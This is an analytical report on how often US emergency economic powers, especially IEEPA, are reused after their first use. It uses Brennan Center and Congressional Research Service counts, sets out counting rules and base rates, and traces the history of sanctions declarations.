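# How Often Dormant Emergency Powers Are Reused After Their First Use

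## Economic powers that governments hold in reserve

Many legislatures give the executive broad economic powers in advance, for use in a crisis or against a threat to national security. Governments use some of these powers every year and never use others. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the main US statute for sanctions, is the extreme case of frequent use. President Jimmy Carter first invoked it in 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. By September 2025, presidents had invoked it in 77 national emergencies, according to *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a regularly updated Congressional Research Service study. By contrast, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, examined 136 powers available in a national emergency and, as of September 2019, could find no use of 67 per cent of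 them.

After a government uses a dormant economic power for the first time, it may use it again within months, on more targets and for purposes that the legislature never discussed, or it may leave the power unused for another forty years. Which of these happens matters to anyone the next use might reach. Since the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to the AI developer Anthropic, that includes the companies that build the most capable AI models.

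A reserve power is a power that a statute gives the executive in advance, to use once a stated condition is met or an official declares that it is.

### Why legislatures delegate in advance

In the seventeenth century, the English philosopher John Locke made the classic argument for giving the executive some latitude. He wrote that a legislature is usually "too numerous, and so too slow" for urgent business, and that no law can provide for every accident. Casey and colleagues describe two ways Americans have applied this idea. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, presidents often acted without authority, risking impeachment and personal lawsuits, and Congress decided afterwards whether to ratify their actions or indemnify them. In the twentieth century, Congress began to grant permission beforehand. President Woodrow Wilson asked for explicit powers for the First World War, and between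 1916 and the end of 1917 Congress passed 22 statutes that let him take control of private property for the war.

Goitein (2025) makes the modern case for holding powers in reserve in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*. She argues that existing law may not fit an unexpected crisis and that a deliberative, two-chamber Congress cannot always respond in time, so the president gets extra leeway until the emergency passes or Congress can act. Protect Democracy's *Presidential emergency powers, explained* (2024) gives much the same reason, with natural disasters and public health emergencies as its examples. Goitein and Protect Democracy both sharply criticize how presidents have used these powers, so the principle of holding them in reserve has fairly wide support.

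People disagree more about how much power Congress needs to hand over. Canaparo and Larkin (2023), in *The Constitution and Emergencies*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, point out that Congress sits for eleven months a year, that the president can recall it, and that it declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor. They would limit any emergency a president declares to two years, and repeal emergency laws for situations where Congress could respond fast enough itself. Their model is the militia legislation of 1792, which expired after two years. Before calling out the militia against an insurrection, the president had to attempt a peaceful solution and get a judge to certify that local law enforcement could not cope.

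This argument is persuasive against emergencies declared over slow-moving problems such as student debt, where Congress has had years to decide. It is less persuasive against asset freezes, because a public debate about a foreign government's bank deposits would give that government time to move them.

Powers that Congress grants without an expiry date tend to remain law. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021) reports that a Senate committee counted about 470 emergency provisions in 1973. Of the 136 powers in the Brennan Center's 2019 tally, 58 were more than 50 years old, and at least four were plainly obsolete, including a power over an island in the Panama Canal Zone, which the United States no longer controls. Repealing a power requires a new statute, which the president who would lose the power can veto. Old powers therefore accumulate, and a later president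 can use one without asking Congress again.

### Powers that need a declared emergency

Depending on the power, the president must declare an emergency, an official must make a finding that the statute requires, or an agency need only make an ordinary administrative decision before the power can be used.

Congress's *National Emergencies Act* (1976) sets the procedure for declarations and grants no economic powers of its own. The president publishes the declaration, sends it to Congress, and must name the provisions of law he means to use before he uses any of them. The emergency lapses after a year unless he publishes a notice of continuation in the ninety days before the anniversary. Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution, which the president can veto. (The original act let Congress do this without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled out such "legislative vetoes"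 in 1983.)

The act does not define an emergency, and few of the powers available in one carry a serious test of their own. The Brennan Center counts 136 such powers, 96 of which require only that the president sign an emergency declaration. Another 12 add a token condition, such as an agency head certifying that the measure is necessary, and 15 add a more substantive one. The remaining 13 require Congress to declare an emergency.

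IEEPA grew out of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, one of Wilson's 22 wartime statutes. Section 5(b) let the president investigate, regulate or prohibit foreign exchange dealings, exports of gold and currency, and transfers of credit or property between the United States and other countries. In the 1930s Congress extended the act to national emergencies in peacetime, and presidents later used it for sanctions during the Cold War. In the 1970s, congressional committees found that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than forty years. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act and, a year later, with IEEPA, which it intended as a narrower replacement.

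IEEPA applies to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. Once the president has declared an emergency over that threat, he can block dealings in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. He can also regulate or prohibit foreign exchange transactions, bank transfers that involve foreign interests, and the import or export of currency and securities. The United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter bars him from using the act to restrict personal communications, published information, ordinary travel or, in most circumstances, humanitarian donations. He can confiscate foreign property only during armed hostilities or after an attack. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources,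 Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the act's power to "regulate" importation does not authorise tariffs.

Under the United States Code's *War and National Defense* title, the president must issue a new declaration to use IEEPA against each new threat. This also makes IEEPA unusually easy to study, because there is a dated, public document for every new purpose.

### Powers that need a finding or an agency decision

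The main tariff statutes require an investigation or a finding before the government can act. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president adjust imports that the Secretary of Commerce has found to threaten national security (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the US Trade Representative can impose duties after investigating unfair foreign trade practices. IEEPA, by contrast, requires no agency investigation or findings, as the Congressional Research Service notes. An investigation can take months and produces reasons that an importer can dispute, whereas an emergency declaration can take effect on the day the president signs it.

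A legal requirement to make a finding before using a power can still be easy to meet. One statute lets the president send weapons from US military stocks to a foreign country if he determines that an "unforeseen emergency exists" and that no other law can meet the need. The Brennan Center's *A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (2018) records 57 uses of this power between 1988 and 2017, or nearly two a year.

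Export controls require even fewer formal steps. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive standing authority to require licences for exports of goods, software and technology, and the Commerce Department administers the system. The department maintains the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company immediately, without a published rule. When an older statute, the Export Administration Act, lapsed, presidents used IEEPA, an emergency law, to keep enforcing its controls.

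The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, a product of the Korean War, also works without a declared emergency. Neenan and Nicastro (2023), in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, describe its three surviving parts:

- Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other customers' orders.
- Title III lets him expand production with loans, purchase commitments and equipment for private factories.
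- Title VII covers, among other things, voluntary agreements among firms and assessments of the industrial base, for which the government can collect information from companies.

Every use of the Defense Production Act must serve the "national defense", but Congress has gradually widened that term to include natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other national emergencies. A standing executive order delegates the Title I powers to cabinet secretaries, so their departments can use them without new action by the president.

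The DPA also shows that expiry dates can end emergency powers. Congress let four of the original seven titles lapse in 1953, including those for requisitioning property and controlling wages and prices. Most of what remains needs periodic renewal, which Congress had granted 53 times by 2023.

### Emergency laws and standing powers

In the strict sense, an emergency law is one that the president can use only after an emergency declaration. IEEPA and the other powers that depend on the National Emergencies Act meet this definition, as did the Trading with the Enemy Act in the decades when it applied in peacetime. The DPA, export control law and section 232 do not, because they are standing national-security powers. The Congressional Research Service likewise separates continuously available powers, citing the DPA as its example, from standby powers that stay dormant until the president declares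 an emergency.

Canaparo and Larkin apply the strict definition even to drastic measures. They exclude the federal eviction moratorium during the COVID-19 pandemic because the agency that issued it claimed to be using a normal power it had always held. Goitein uses a looser definition. She calls the Insurrection Act and the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 "clearly emergency powers" because they give the president extraordinary powers for extraordinary circumstances, although neither requires an emergency declaration.

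The looser test is better for studying reuse because the legal label is a poor guide to practice. Goitein herself observes that presidents have treated IEEPA from the start as a general grant of sanctions authority. Most of the emergencies now in effect underpin sanctions of this kind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions*. An Entity List entry can cut a foreign company off from its American suppliers as abruptly as an emergency order can. In both cases, Congress wrote the broad terms years earlier, and the executive decides whether they apply.

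The label does affect how complete the evidence is. Emergency declarations have to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but an "is informed" letter may never become public, so any count of such letters is a minimum.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases. The set is the reference class. The Brennan Center's figures make a small example. If 67 per cent of 136 powers had no recorded use, then about 91 had none and about 45 had at least one. Six of those had more than ten. Suppose the outcome of interest is heavy use, meaning more than ten uses. With all 136 powers as the reference class, the base rate is

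6 ÷ 136 ≈ 4 per cent.

With only the powers that somebody had used at least once, it is

6 ÷ 45 ≈ 13 per cent.

The same six powers appear in both calculations. The smaller class excludes powers that were never used, so it suits a forecaster who already knows that a power has been used.

Forecasters want a figure like this because a power used only once has almost no track record. About 39 of the 45 powers in the smaller class had never been used more than ten times, so a forecaster can start at 13 per cent and then adjust for factors such as how easily the power can be activated, who holds office, or whether a court has objected. Without such a figure, people tend to rely on the most famous case, IEEPA, which would suggest that one use leads to dozens.

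The 13 per cent figure is still crude. It doesn't cover a fixed period, and a power from 2002 has had far less time to accumulate uses than one from 1917. The 136 powers also include some with little relevance to sanctions, such as a rule that lets members of the Coast Guard serve as notaries public. A class of only economic powers would be a closer match, but it would contain far fewer cases, so one unusual power could swing the result.

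Even a count of zero uses depends on a judgement about what counts as a use. For many powers, the Brennan Center's entry of zero means that the legal database Westlaw showed no relevant reference. One of them allows the military to take over Fort McHenry, a historic site in Baltimore, in a national emergency. The Coast Guard trained at the fort during the Second World War, but the power counts as unused because the War Department had leased part of the site instead of invoking the statute.

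## What counts as dormant, as a first use and as reuse

Fort McHenry is an easy case because nobody invoked the statute. Cases are harder when an official signed something, because whether that was a first use of the power, a second use or neither depends on the counting rule.

A power is dormant if no government has ever used it, or if none has used it for at least ten years. Its first use is the first formal exercise since enactment, usually an order, a proclamation or a finding. A novel use is the first exercise on a new kind of target or for a new purpose, whether or not anyone had used the power before. Reuse is a later, separate formal exercise of the same power. The speed of reuse is the time from a first or novel use to the next separate use. The breadth of reuse is the extent to which later uses cover more targets, new kinds of target or new purposes. A threatened use is an official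 statement, made without a formal order, that the government will use a power unless someone complies.

A 1953 law on farm imports illustrates these terms. It lets the president impose emergency fees and limits on agricultural imports without waiting for advice from the International Trade Commission. The Brennan Center lists four proclamations under it: on dry milk mixtures in March 1976, on sugar in November 1977, on sugar again in January 1978 and on peanuts in December 1980. The January 1978 proclamation replaced sugar fees that the Secretary of Agriculture had found too low, so it counts as an amendment rather than a reuse. That leaves one first recorded use and two reuses, which extended the power to sugar and peanuts. The first reuse came after about twenty months. Counting every proclamation would give three reuses, two of them only ten weeks apart.

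The ten-year threshold for dormancy is a convention, and changing it changes the results. Since 1931, presidents have been able to suspend minimum wage rules on federal construction contracts in a national emergency. They did so in 1934, 1971, 1992 and 2005, leaving gaps of 37, 21 and 13 years. Under a ten-year threshold, the power was dormant before all three reuses, but under a 25-year threshold it was dormant only before the 1971 reuse. A possible suspension during the Second World War would shorten the longest gap. The catalogue's June 2024 edition lists no use after 2005. The wait since then is censored, meaning that observation ended before any reuse and only a minimum waiting time is known.

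### The Brennan Center's catalogue

Goitein oversaw the two-year project behind the catalogue and described it in *Examining Potential Reforms of Emergency Powers* (2022). The researchers collected the statutory powers that a declaration of national emergency makes available, then searched Westlaw and other records for every time someone had invoked one. They did not count orders that only delegate a power, such as a 1968 order giving the Secretary of Defense authority over the careers of reserve warrant officers.

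The June 2024 edition lists 150 powers, up from 136 in 2019, and most of the additions come from two annual defence bills. One of the new powers lets the Pentagon, in an emergency, postpone its yearly assessments of sexual harassment at the military academies. About two-thirds of the powers in the 2024 edition still have no recorded use.

The best-known figure from the catalogue, that 67 per cent of the powers have never been used, has circulated in an ambiguous form. The source of the confusion is the Brennan Center's *President Has Extraordinary Authority Under Emergency Declarations That Have Gone Unchecked* (2018), the press release that launched the catalogue. It mentions 58 laws more than fifty years old and adds that "67 percent of them appear to have never been invoked". Read literally, that is a share of the 58. The 2019 table settles the matter:

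| Group | Powers | No recorded use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All powers | 136 | 91 | 67% |
| Enacted by 1968 | 58 | 35 | 60% |
| Enacted after 1968 | 78 | 56 | 72% |

The 67 per cent is therefore a share of the whole catalogue, as the Brennan Center explains in its summary. The older laws have been used somewhat more, which is unsurprising because presidents have had them much longer.

The true share of never-used powers is probably below 67 per cent, because the catalogue misses some uses. In June 2024 the Brennan Center still marked a 2003 power over student loans as unused, although Goitein recounts that President Joe Biden had invoked an emergency power in 2022 to cancel student debt. Less publicised uses are harder to find. For example, some shipowners sign agreements to make vessels available in an emergency, and the Brennan Center notes that Westlaw would probably record only lawsuits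 over that power, not each time the government called on a ship.

The catalogue is also limited to powers that depend on a national emergency, so it omits section 232 tariffs, export controls and most of the DPA. It is useful for estimating a rough base rate and testing a counting rule, but the main economic powers need separate lists.

### Hard cases

If a president issues an order and then amends it twelve times, counting documents gives thirteen uses, but the president may have decided to use the power only once. Many amendments are administrative. One change to the Coast Guard's mobilisation orders after the attacks of September 11, 2001 only replaced the Secretary of Transportation with the Secretary of Homeland Security. Others are substantive. In October 2017 President Donald Trump amended the 2001 order that had called up reservists, and invoked two further powers to bring retired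 pilots back to an Air Force that was short of them. The sensible rule is to count amendments separately unless they reach a new kind of target or serve a new purpose, in which case they are novel uses. The same rule applies to the orders Carter issued on Iran after his first.

The reuse rate depends heavily on what counts as a separate use. Of the 45 powers with a recorded use in the 2019 catalogue, the government had used about 20 (44 per cent) in more than one emergency or on clearly separate occasions. If each order counts as a use, the number of reused powers rises to about 29 (64 per cent).

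Counting yearly renewals as uses would distort the count even more. By September 2019 presidents had invoked IEEPA in 55 declared emergencies, and according to the Brennan Center, annual renewals continue for about nine years on average. Including them would turn 55 uses into roughly 550. Secrecy orders on patent applications raise the same problem, since 5,792 were in force at the end of fiscal year 2018 but the government had issued only 85 of them that year. A renewal doesn't apply the power to anyone new, so it is not a reuse. It is still worth recording, because an emergency that stays in force can be used for later purposes. Goitein points out that President George W. Bush relied on the September 11 emergency to call up reservists for the Iraq War.

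Some powers are in constant use, but only in one part of the economy. A 1958 law lets agencies make and amend defence contracts outside the normal rules. President Dwight Eisenhower invoked it that November, and agencies have used it ever since. In 2014 President Barack Obama used it to let the US aid agency sign contracts with companies whose staff risked exposure to Ebola. The power was never dormant, but fighting an epidemic abroad looks like a new purpose. Similarly, the Pentagon's routine priority ratings under the DPA are little guide to an industry that has never received one. The first order to such an industry is a novel use, and the speed of reuse is measured from that date.

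Almost any order counts as novel if the categories are narrow enough. If each shipyard is its own category, for example, an order to a second shipyard is novel even though the kind of target is the same. Analysts should therefore use broad categories, such as an industry or a type of organisation, and fix them before looking at what happened next.

Threats are the hardest to count. If an official threatens a company with an order and the company gives way, the power has worked, but a tally of orders misses it. This gap matters in practice because officials threatened AI companies in 2026. But counting every threat as a use would include empty ones. In 2025 Trump said he would declare a national emergency to keep control of Washington's police if Congress did not extend his 30-day authority. As Goitein observes, none of the emergency powers available to him covers the city's police. Threats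 therefore need a separate tally, limited to powers that a statute confers. When an order follows a threat, the date of the order is the date of use. For example, Trump first raised the idea of an emergency to fund a border wall in early January 2019, but the use dates from his declaration in February.

Finally, a new statute can carry over an old power. The catalogue gives 2006 as the date of one law restricting the sale of American ships to foreigners, but President Woodrow Wilson used an earlier 1916 version to ban such sales in February 1917. Counting only from 2006 would make the power look unused. The catalogue is inconsistent on this point. It dates a law for calling up reserves to 1956 but lists its last use as the Second World War.

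IEEPA, the narrower replacement for the Trading with the Enemy Act, is harder to classify. Goitein explains that Congress carried over language from the older act so that presidents could keep export controls running if the export statute lapsed. Carter's 1979 order was either another use of a 62-year-old power, if IEEPA continued the older act, or the first use of a two-year-old power, if IEEPA was new. The second reading is better because Congress changed the conditions for using the power. A law that Congress has only renumbered or re-enacted in substance should keep its earlier history of use.

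### Why the list of cases has to come first

People who study emergency powers tend to begin with the ones they have heard of, and they have heard of them because governments keep using them. This selection bias makes reuse look more common than it is. Governments have reused all six powers in the 2019 catalogue with more than ten uses, but only 44 per cent of the 45 powers with any recorded use.

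Surprising revivals also attract attention. Presidents used the Alien Enemies Act in the War of 1812 and both world wars, and Trump used it again in 2025 to deport Venezuelans. A study built from news coverage would include that case but miss dozens of powers that stayed unused over the same decades.

The remedy is to take cases from a list fixed before the outcomes were known, and to keep every entry. The 2019 catalogue works well for this because it was compiled as an inventory, before anyone could have known what presidents would do in the 2020s. However, it lists only laws still in force, which biases it by leaving out powers that Congress repealed or let lapse, such as the DPA titles that expired in 1953.

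### Two questions with different answers

In the 2019 catalogue, governments had used 45 of 136 powers (33 per cent) at least once, and had used about 20 of those 45 (44 per cent) again. Neither figure covers a fixed period.

Following the same powers forward to the June 2024 edition gives a cleaner comparison over just under five years:

- Of the 91 powers with no recorded use in 2019, one gained a first use (1 per cent).
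- Of the 22 powers that the government had used in only one emergency, three came into use again (14 per cent).

Adding the student loan power missing from the catalogue raises the first figure to 2 per cent. The gap remains wide, and its direction is plausible because a power that was useful once is more likely to be useful again than one that no president has ever needed.

These percentages rest on much less evidence than they appear to, though. All four changes come from a single order of March 27, 2020, in which Trump mobilised reservists against COVID-19, and all four powers concern Coast Guard personnel. Without the pandemic, both rates would have been zero. In the older record, too, one decision can appear as several cases. On September 14, 2001, Bush invoked nine of the catalogue's powers in response to one attack, seven of them for the first time on record.

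When forecasting the use of a power that nobody has used, the relevant rate is the first one, 67 per cent. The second rate applies once a government has used the power.

### The counting rules

These rules apply to every count from here on:

1. **Power.** Each grant of authority with its own legal condition is one power. It keeps its history if the legislature renumbers it or re-enacts it in substance, and starts afresh if the legislature changes the condition for using it or whom it can reach.
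2. **Use.** A use is a formal exercise of the power, dated to the order, rule or letter. Delegating a power is not a use. An exercise that a court later blocks still is, with the ruling noted beside it.
3. **Separate use.** Orders under one declared emergency count as a single use unless one reaches a new kind of target or serves a new purpose. For powers that need no declaration, each order, rule or letter that restricts someone not already covered counts separately.
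4. **Amendments and renewals.** These go in their own tally. An amendment that brings in a new kind of target or a new purpose is a novel use.
5. **Threats.** These also have their own tally, and the official must be threatening to use a power that exists in law.
6. **Waiting times.** If no reuse has occurred by the end of observation, the case stays in the data as a minimum waiting time.
7. **Choice of cases.** Cases come from a list fixed in advance, including powers with one use or none. Several powers invoked in the same order count as one event when judging how much evidence there is.

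## Repeated use: national emergencies and sanctions

Under these rules, IEEPA counts as a new power from 1977, separate from the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. This section covers the older act first because Congress designed IEEPA to stop presidents from using emergency powers as they had under that act.

### The 1917 act in peacetime

In 1921 Congress ended many of Wilson's war powers but kept the Trading with the Enemy Act, because the government still held a large amount of foreign property from the war. The act's financial powers, in section 5(b), were still in force during the bank runs of 1933. On March 6, President Franklin Roosevelt used them to suspend all banking in the United States for four days. The country was at peace and most of the transactions were domestic, so his authority was doubtful. Casey and colleagues recount that his predecessor, Herbert Hoover, had considered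 the same step, and Hoover's attorney general saw only a "shoe string" of legal support for it. Congress approved Roosevelt's action three days later, after the House debated the bill for 38 minutes without copies of the text. The new law let presidents use section 5(b) in any national emergency they declared, as well as in war.

The bank closure put the act to a new use more than fifteen years after its enactment. By January 1934, ten months after the closure, Roosevelt was also using the act to regulate every foreign exchange transaction. In 1941 he used it to control consumer credit.

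After that, presidents mostly used old emergency declarations for new purposes. In December 1950, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman declared an emergency and imposed sanctions on North Korea and China. Later presidents cited the same declaration for sanctions on Vietnam, Cuba and Cambodia. In 1968 President Lyndon Johnson relied on it to limit American companies' investment abroad, after Britain devalued the pound. Presidents Eisenhower and John F. Kennedy used Roosevelt's banking emergency to control the hoarding and export of gold. When the export control statute expired in the 1970s, Presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford used the 1917 act to keep its rules in force.

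### The reforms of 1976 and 1977

Little (2025) recounts in *What Is a National Emergency, and How Often Do Presidents Declare Them?* that a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four emergencies still in effect: Roosevelt's from 1933, Truman's from 1950 and two of Nixon's. A House committee then examined the 1917 act and objected that it set no time limit on an emergency and gave Congress no way to end one. The committee also objected that presidents' actions under the act rarely had much to do with the emergency they had declared.

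In 1977 Congress again restricted the 1917 act to wartime and passed IEEPA for peacetime emergencies. IEEPA left out the powers to take ownership of foreign property and to regulate purely domestic transactions, so no president could use it to close the banks as Roosevelt had. In 2001 Congress restored a limited power to take property, which President George W. Bush used on Iraqi assets in 2003. Existing sanctions on Cuba, North Korea, Vietnam and Cambodia could continue under the old act. The House committee described its aim as "improving future use rather than remedying past abuses".

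The committee also reported that emergencies are "by their nature rare and brief" and that a president should declare one only for a specific set of circumstances "and for no other purpose".

### The first ten years of IEEPA

Carter first used IEEPA on November 14, 1979, less than two years after its enactment, to freeze the Iranian government's property. He widened the sanctions in April 1980, stopping almost all transfers of goods, money and credit to Iran on April 7 and banning Iranian imports on April 17. By the time he left office in January 1981, he had issued 12 executive orders on the hostage crisis.

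Whether the April orders were a second use is debatable. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists the April 17 order as a separate declaration, while Casey and colleagues treat the Iran orders as one emergency. The April orders covered private trade, which the first order had not, but they concerned the same country and the same hostages. They are better read as Carter escalating one decision, so they count here as amendments.

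On that reading, the second use came almost four years after the first. The dates in the Brennan Center's list give these gaps:

| Date | Subject of the emergency | Time since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| November 14, 1979 | Iran | first use |
| October 14, 1983 | Export controls | 47 months |
| March 30, 1984 | Export controls | 5½ months |
| May 1, 1985 | Nicaragua | 13 months |
| September 9, 1985 | South Africa | 4 months |
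| January 7, 1986 | Libya | 4 months |
| April 8, 1988 | Panama | 27 months |
| August 2, 1990 | Iraq | 28 months |

By the summer of 1983, IEEPA had been used for only one crisis, and an observer could reasonably have concluded that the reform had worked. The next two emergencies would not have changed that view much, because President Ronald Reagan declared them only to keep existing export rules in force while the export statute lapsed. They count as uses because they served a new purpose, but they added few new restrictions. Nicaragua was the next country to face sanctions under IEEPA, nearly five and a half years after Iran. South Africa and Libya followed within nine months.

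The gaps are also very uneven. The median is 13 months, but a forecaster who used it to predict the next emergency would usually have been wrong by a wide margin.

### The rate since 1990

Casey and colleagues estimate that since 1990 presidents have declared roughly 1.5 new IEEPA emergencies a year and issued about 4.5 executive orders a year citing the act. About two in three orders therefore changed or extended an existing emergency.

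The first of those figures looks slightly low. The same study counts 69 IEEPA emergencies up to January 2024, and seven of them came before 1990. That leaves 62 in 34 years, or 1.8 a year. The Brennan Center's list gives the same total for the period once the order of April 17, 1980 is left out, so the two can be combined:

| Period | New IEEPA emergencies | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1989 | 6 | 0.6 |
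| 1990–1999 | 19 | 1.9 |
| 2000–2009 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 2010–2019 | 17 | 1.7 |
| 2020–2023 | 12 | 3.0 |
| 2024–August 2026 | 11 | 4.1 |

The rate tripled after 1990, stayed roughly level for thirty years and then rose again. Counts by president, which include emergencies that did not involve IEEPA, follow a similar pattern. Little puts Bill Clinton's total at 17 in eight years. WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* gives 14 for George W. Bush and 12 for Obama, also in eight years each, then 13 for Trump's first term and 11 for Biden's single term. The yearly rate fell from 2.1 under Clinton to 1.5 under Obama, then rose to 3.3 in Trump's first term and was 2.8 under Biden, so one president's habits cannot explain all of the recent increase.

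The last row of the table needs more caution. Casey and colleagues raised their count from 69 to 77 between January 2024 and September 2025, and five of the declarations on the Brennan Center's list for 2025 supported tariffs. The Supreme Court ended that use in February 2026, though Cleary Trade Watch's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) says the ruling left the president's sanctions powers mostly intact. A forecast based on the 2025 pace would therefore include tariff emergencies, which presidents can no longer usefully declare.

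Trump has since declared at least three more emergencies. Two came in January 2026, one over Venezuelan oil revenue and one over Cuba. The third, declared on August 26 in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), concerns foreign-made equipment in the electricity grid. These bring the total to at least 80. The Brennan Center's list would put the total at 85, partly because it includes the second Iran order and a January 2025 cybersecurity order that the center itself describes as modifying an earlier one.

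Declarations that do not use IEEPA have been far rarer. Goitein counts only five before 2019, all responses to sudden events such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. A likely reason for the difference is that presidents always have some foreign government or group they want to pressure, while few hurricanes or epidemics call for a national emergency. An easy procedure cannot by itself explain why presidents use IEEPA so often, because they follow the same procedure for both kinds of declaration.

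### Emergencies that do not end

IEEPA emergencies have also tended to last for years. Casey and colleagues find that those declared in the 1980s lasted an average of four years, compared with 11 years for those from the 1990s and 15 for those from the 2000s. The emergencies that presidents have ended lasted 6.5 years on average, but that figure understates the typical length because the longest-running ones are still open. The 15-year average for the 2000s will also rise, since many of those emergencies continue.

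As a result, the number of emergencies in force can grow even when presidents declare new ones at a steady rate. Steil's Council on Foreign Relations post, *What is an "International Emergency," and Who Gets to Decide?*, shows that the number has climbed since the mid-1980s, and faster in the past two decades. In January 2024, 39 of the 69 emergencies declared by then were in force. By September 2025, 46 of 77 were, a net increase of seven from eight new declarations. No equally careful count covers late 2026, but *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, an undated newsletter article from The Preamble, gives 48 active emergencies of all kinds.

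The oldest national emergency still in effect is the one Carter declared over Iran. Trump extended it into a 48th year in a notice dated November 3, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (White House, 2026). The stated reasons are that relations with Iran have not returned to normal and that the two countries are still carrying out the January 1981 agreements that settled the hostage crisis.

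Congress never voted to end a national emergency between 1976 and 2019. Members introduced 15 resolutions to end emergencies between 2019 and January 2024, including five aimed at IEEPA emergencies, but no emergency has ended without the president's agreement.

### How the 1977 rule affects the totals

Presidents declared 80 emergencies under IEEPA in 47 years, compared with four under the 1917 act in the previous four decades. Part of the difference arises because each independent use of IEEPA needs its own declaration. Truman's Korean emergency alone supported sanctions on five countries and a limit on investment abroad, which would probably have taken five or six declarations under the 1977 rule.

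A fairer comparison counts purposes. The history that Casey and colleagues give contains about eleven for the 1917 act between 1933 and 1976:

- sanctions on North Korea and China together, and on Vietnam, Cuba and Cambodia separately
- controls on banks, foreign exchange, consumer credit, gold, investment abroad and exports
- Nixon's import surcharge of 1971.

The older act was used for one new purpose every four years, while IEEPA's 80 emergencies average about 1.7 a year, nearly seven times as many. The count for the older act comes from a summary history that surely misses some uses, and some IEEPA emergencies repeat earlier ones. But even if half of the 80 were repeats, IEEPA's rate would still be more than three times the older act's. The change in procedure explains some of the growth, and presidents' greater use of sanctions explains more.

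Some IEEPA declarations repeat earlier ones. Three of the five declarations in 1994 replaced an earlier emergency on the same subject. In June 2012 an emergency over Russian uranium lapsed because the renewal notice did not appear in time, and Obama declared a new one four days later. Under the counting rules these are renewals, although they appear on both lists as new emergencies.

The totals leave out cases in which presidents expanded an existing emergency instead of declaring a new one. In May 2019 Trump declared an emergency over foreign threats to information and communications technology. He used it in August 2020 for an order against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and in January 2021 for an order against other Chinese software. Biden used it again in June 2021 to protect Americans' personal data. All of these orders are listed under one emergency, although within 15 months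 Trump had applied it to a new kind of target, a single consumer app.

Congress also adds to the undercount. In 1986 it directed Reagan to use IEEPA's powers to help Haiti recover assets allegedly stolen by its former ruler, Jean-Claude Duvalier, and waived the requirement to declare a national emergency. It has written similar instructions into many sanctions laws since. Some scholars cited by Casey and colleagues take this as evidence that IEEPA is a quick way to carry out what Congress wants. That fairly describes those statutes, but not the emergencies that presidents declare on their own initiative.

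### From governments to individuals

Early sanctions targeted foreign governments and their countries' trade. On November 16, 1990, eleven years after the first use, President George H. W. Bush declared the first emergency that did not concern a particular place, over the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Clinton then turned to organisations and private individuals. He sanctioned UNITA, an Angolan political party, in 1993. In January 1995 he added terrorists who threatened the Middle East peace process, and that October, Colombian drug traffickers.

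In June 2001 George W. Bush removed another limit by allowing sanctions against American citizens. Earlier orders had applied to "foreign persons", but his order on people threatening stability in the western Balkans dropped the word "foreign". Several later orders did the same, including the one he issued against terrorists and their supporters after September 11.

Later emergencies covered international criminal organisations (2011), people behind serious cyber attacks (2015), and human rights abusers and corrupt officials (2017). In June 2020 Trump declared one against people associated with the International Criminal Court, which tries war crimes. In August 2023, to protect national security, Biden used IEEPA to restrict Americans' investments in certain technologies in "countries of concern". Johnson had also limited investment abroad in 1968, to protect the balance of payments.

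Presidents have also given a wider range of reasons over time. Carter's first order cited "the situation in Iran". Reagan cited human rights for the first time in 1985, in the order on South Africa, and later presidents added slavery, religious persecution, corruption and the undermining of democracy.

Officials can also add targets to orders of this newer type without the president's involvement. Clinton's order on drug traffickers named its first targets in an annex. It then let the Treasury Secretary, after consulting other departments, add anyone who played a significant role in the trade or gave the named traffickers material help, along with any business they owned or controlled. A company or bank can therefore come under sanctions years after the president declared the emergency, which makes the declaration a poor measure of how many people the emergency reaches.

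### Programmes that presidents revived

The cyber and court programmes were both novel uses of emergency powers, but presidents returned to them in different ways. The cyber emergency has stayed in force since Obama declared it on April 1, 2015, so each president could build on it without declaring another. Obama first amended it on December 28, 2016, almost 21 months after declaring it, and Trump and Biden have each amended it twice since. Biden's first amendment, in October 2023, was part of his executive order on artificial intelligence, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

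Biden ended the court emergency in April 2021, less than ten months after Trump had declared it. Trump declared a new one on February 6, 2025, 17 days after he returned to office and four years and eight months after the first declaration. Trump also declared an emergency over foreign equipment in the electricity grid in May 2020. Biden suspended that order for 90 days on taking office, and no later notice seems to have continued or ended the emergency. Trump declared another grid emergency in August 2026, more than six years after the first.

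In both cases the wait depended mainly on elections. Averaging such gaps would give the impression that presidents take about five years to return to an idea, but in one of these cases the same president returned to it almost as soon as he could.

Countries offer a larger sample. The Brennan Center's list contains 12 where a president ended an IEEPA emergency and no other emergency then covered the same country. Presidents later declared a new one for three of them (25 per cent):

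- Burma, after four years and four months
- Libya, after six years and five months
- Nicaragua, after 28 years and eight months.

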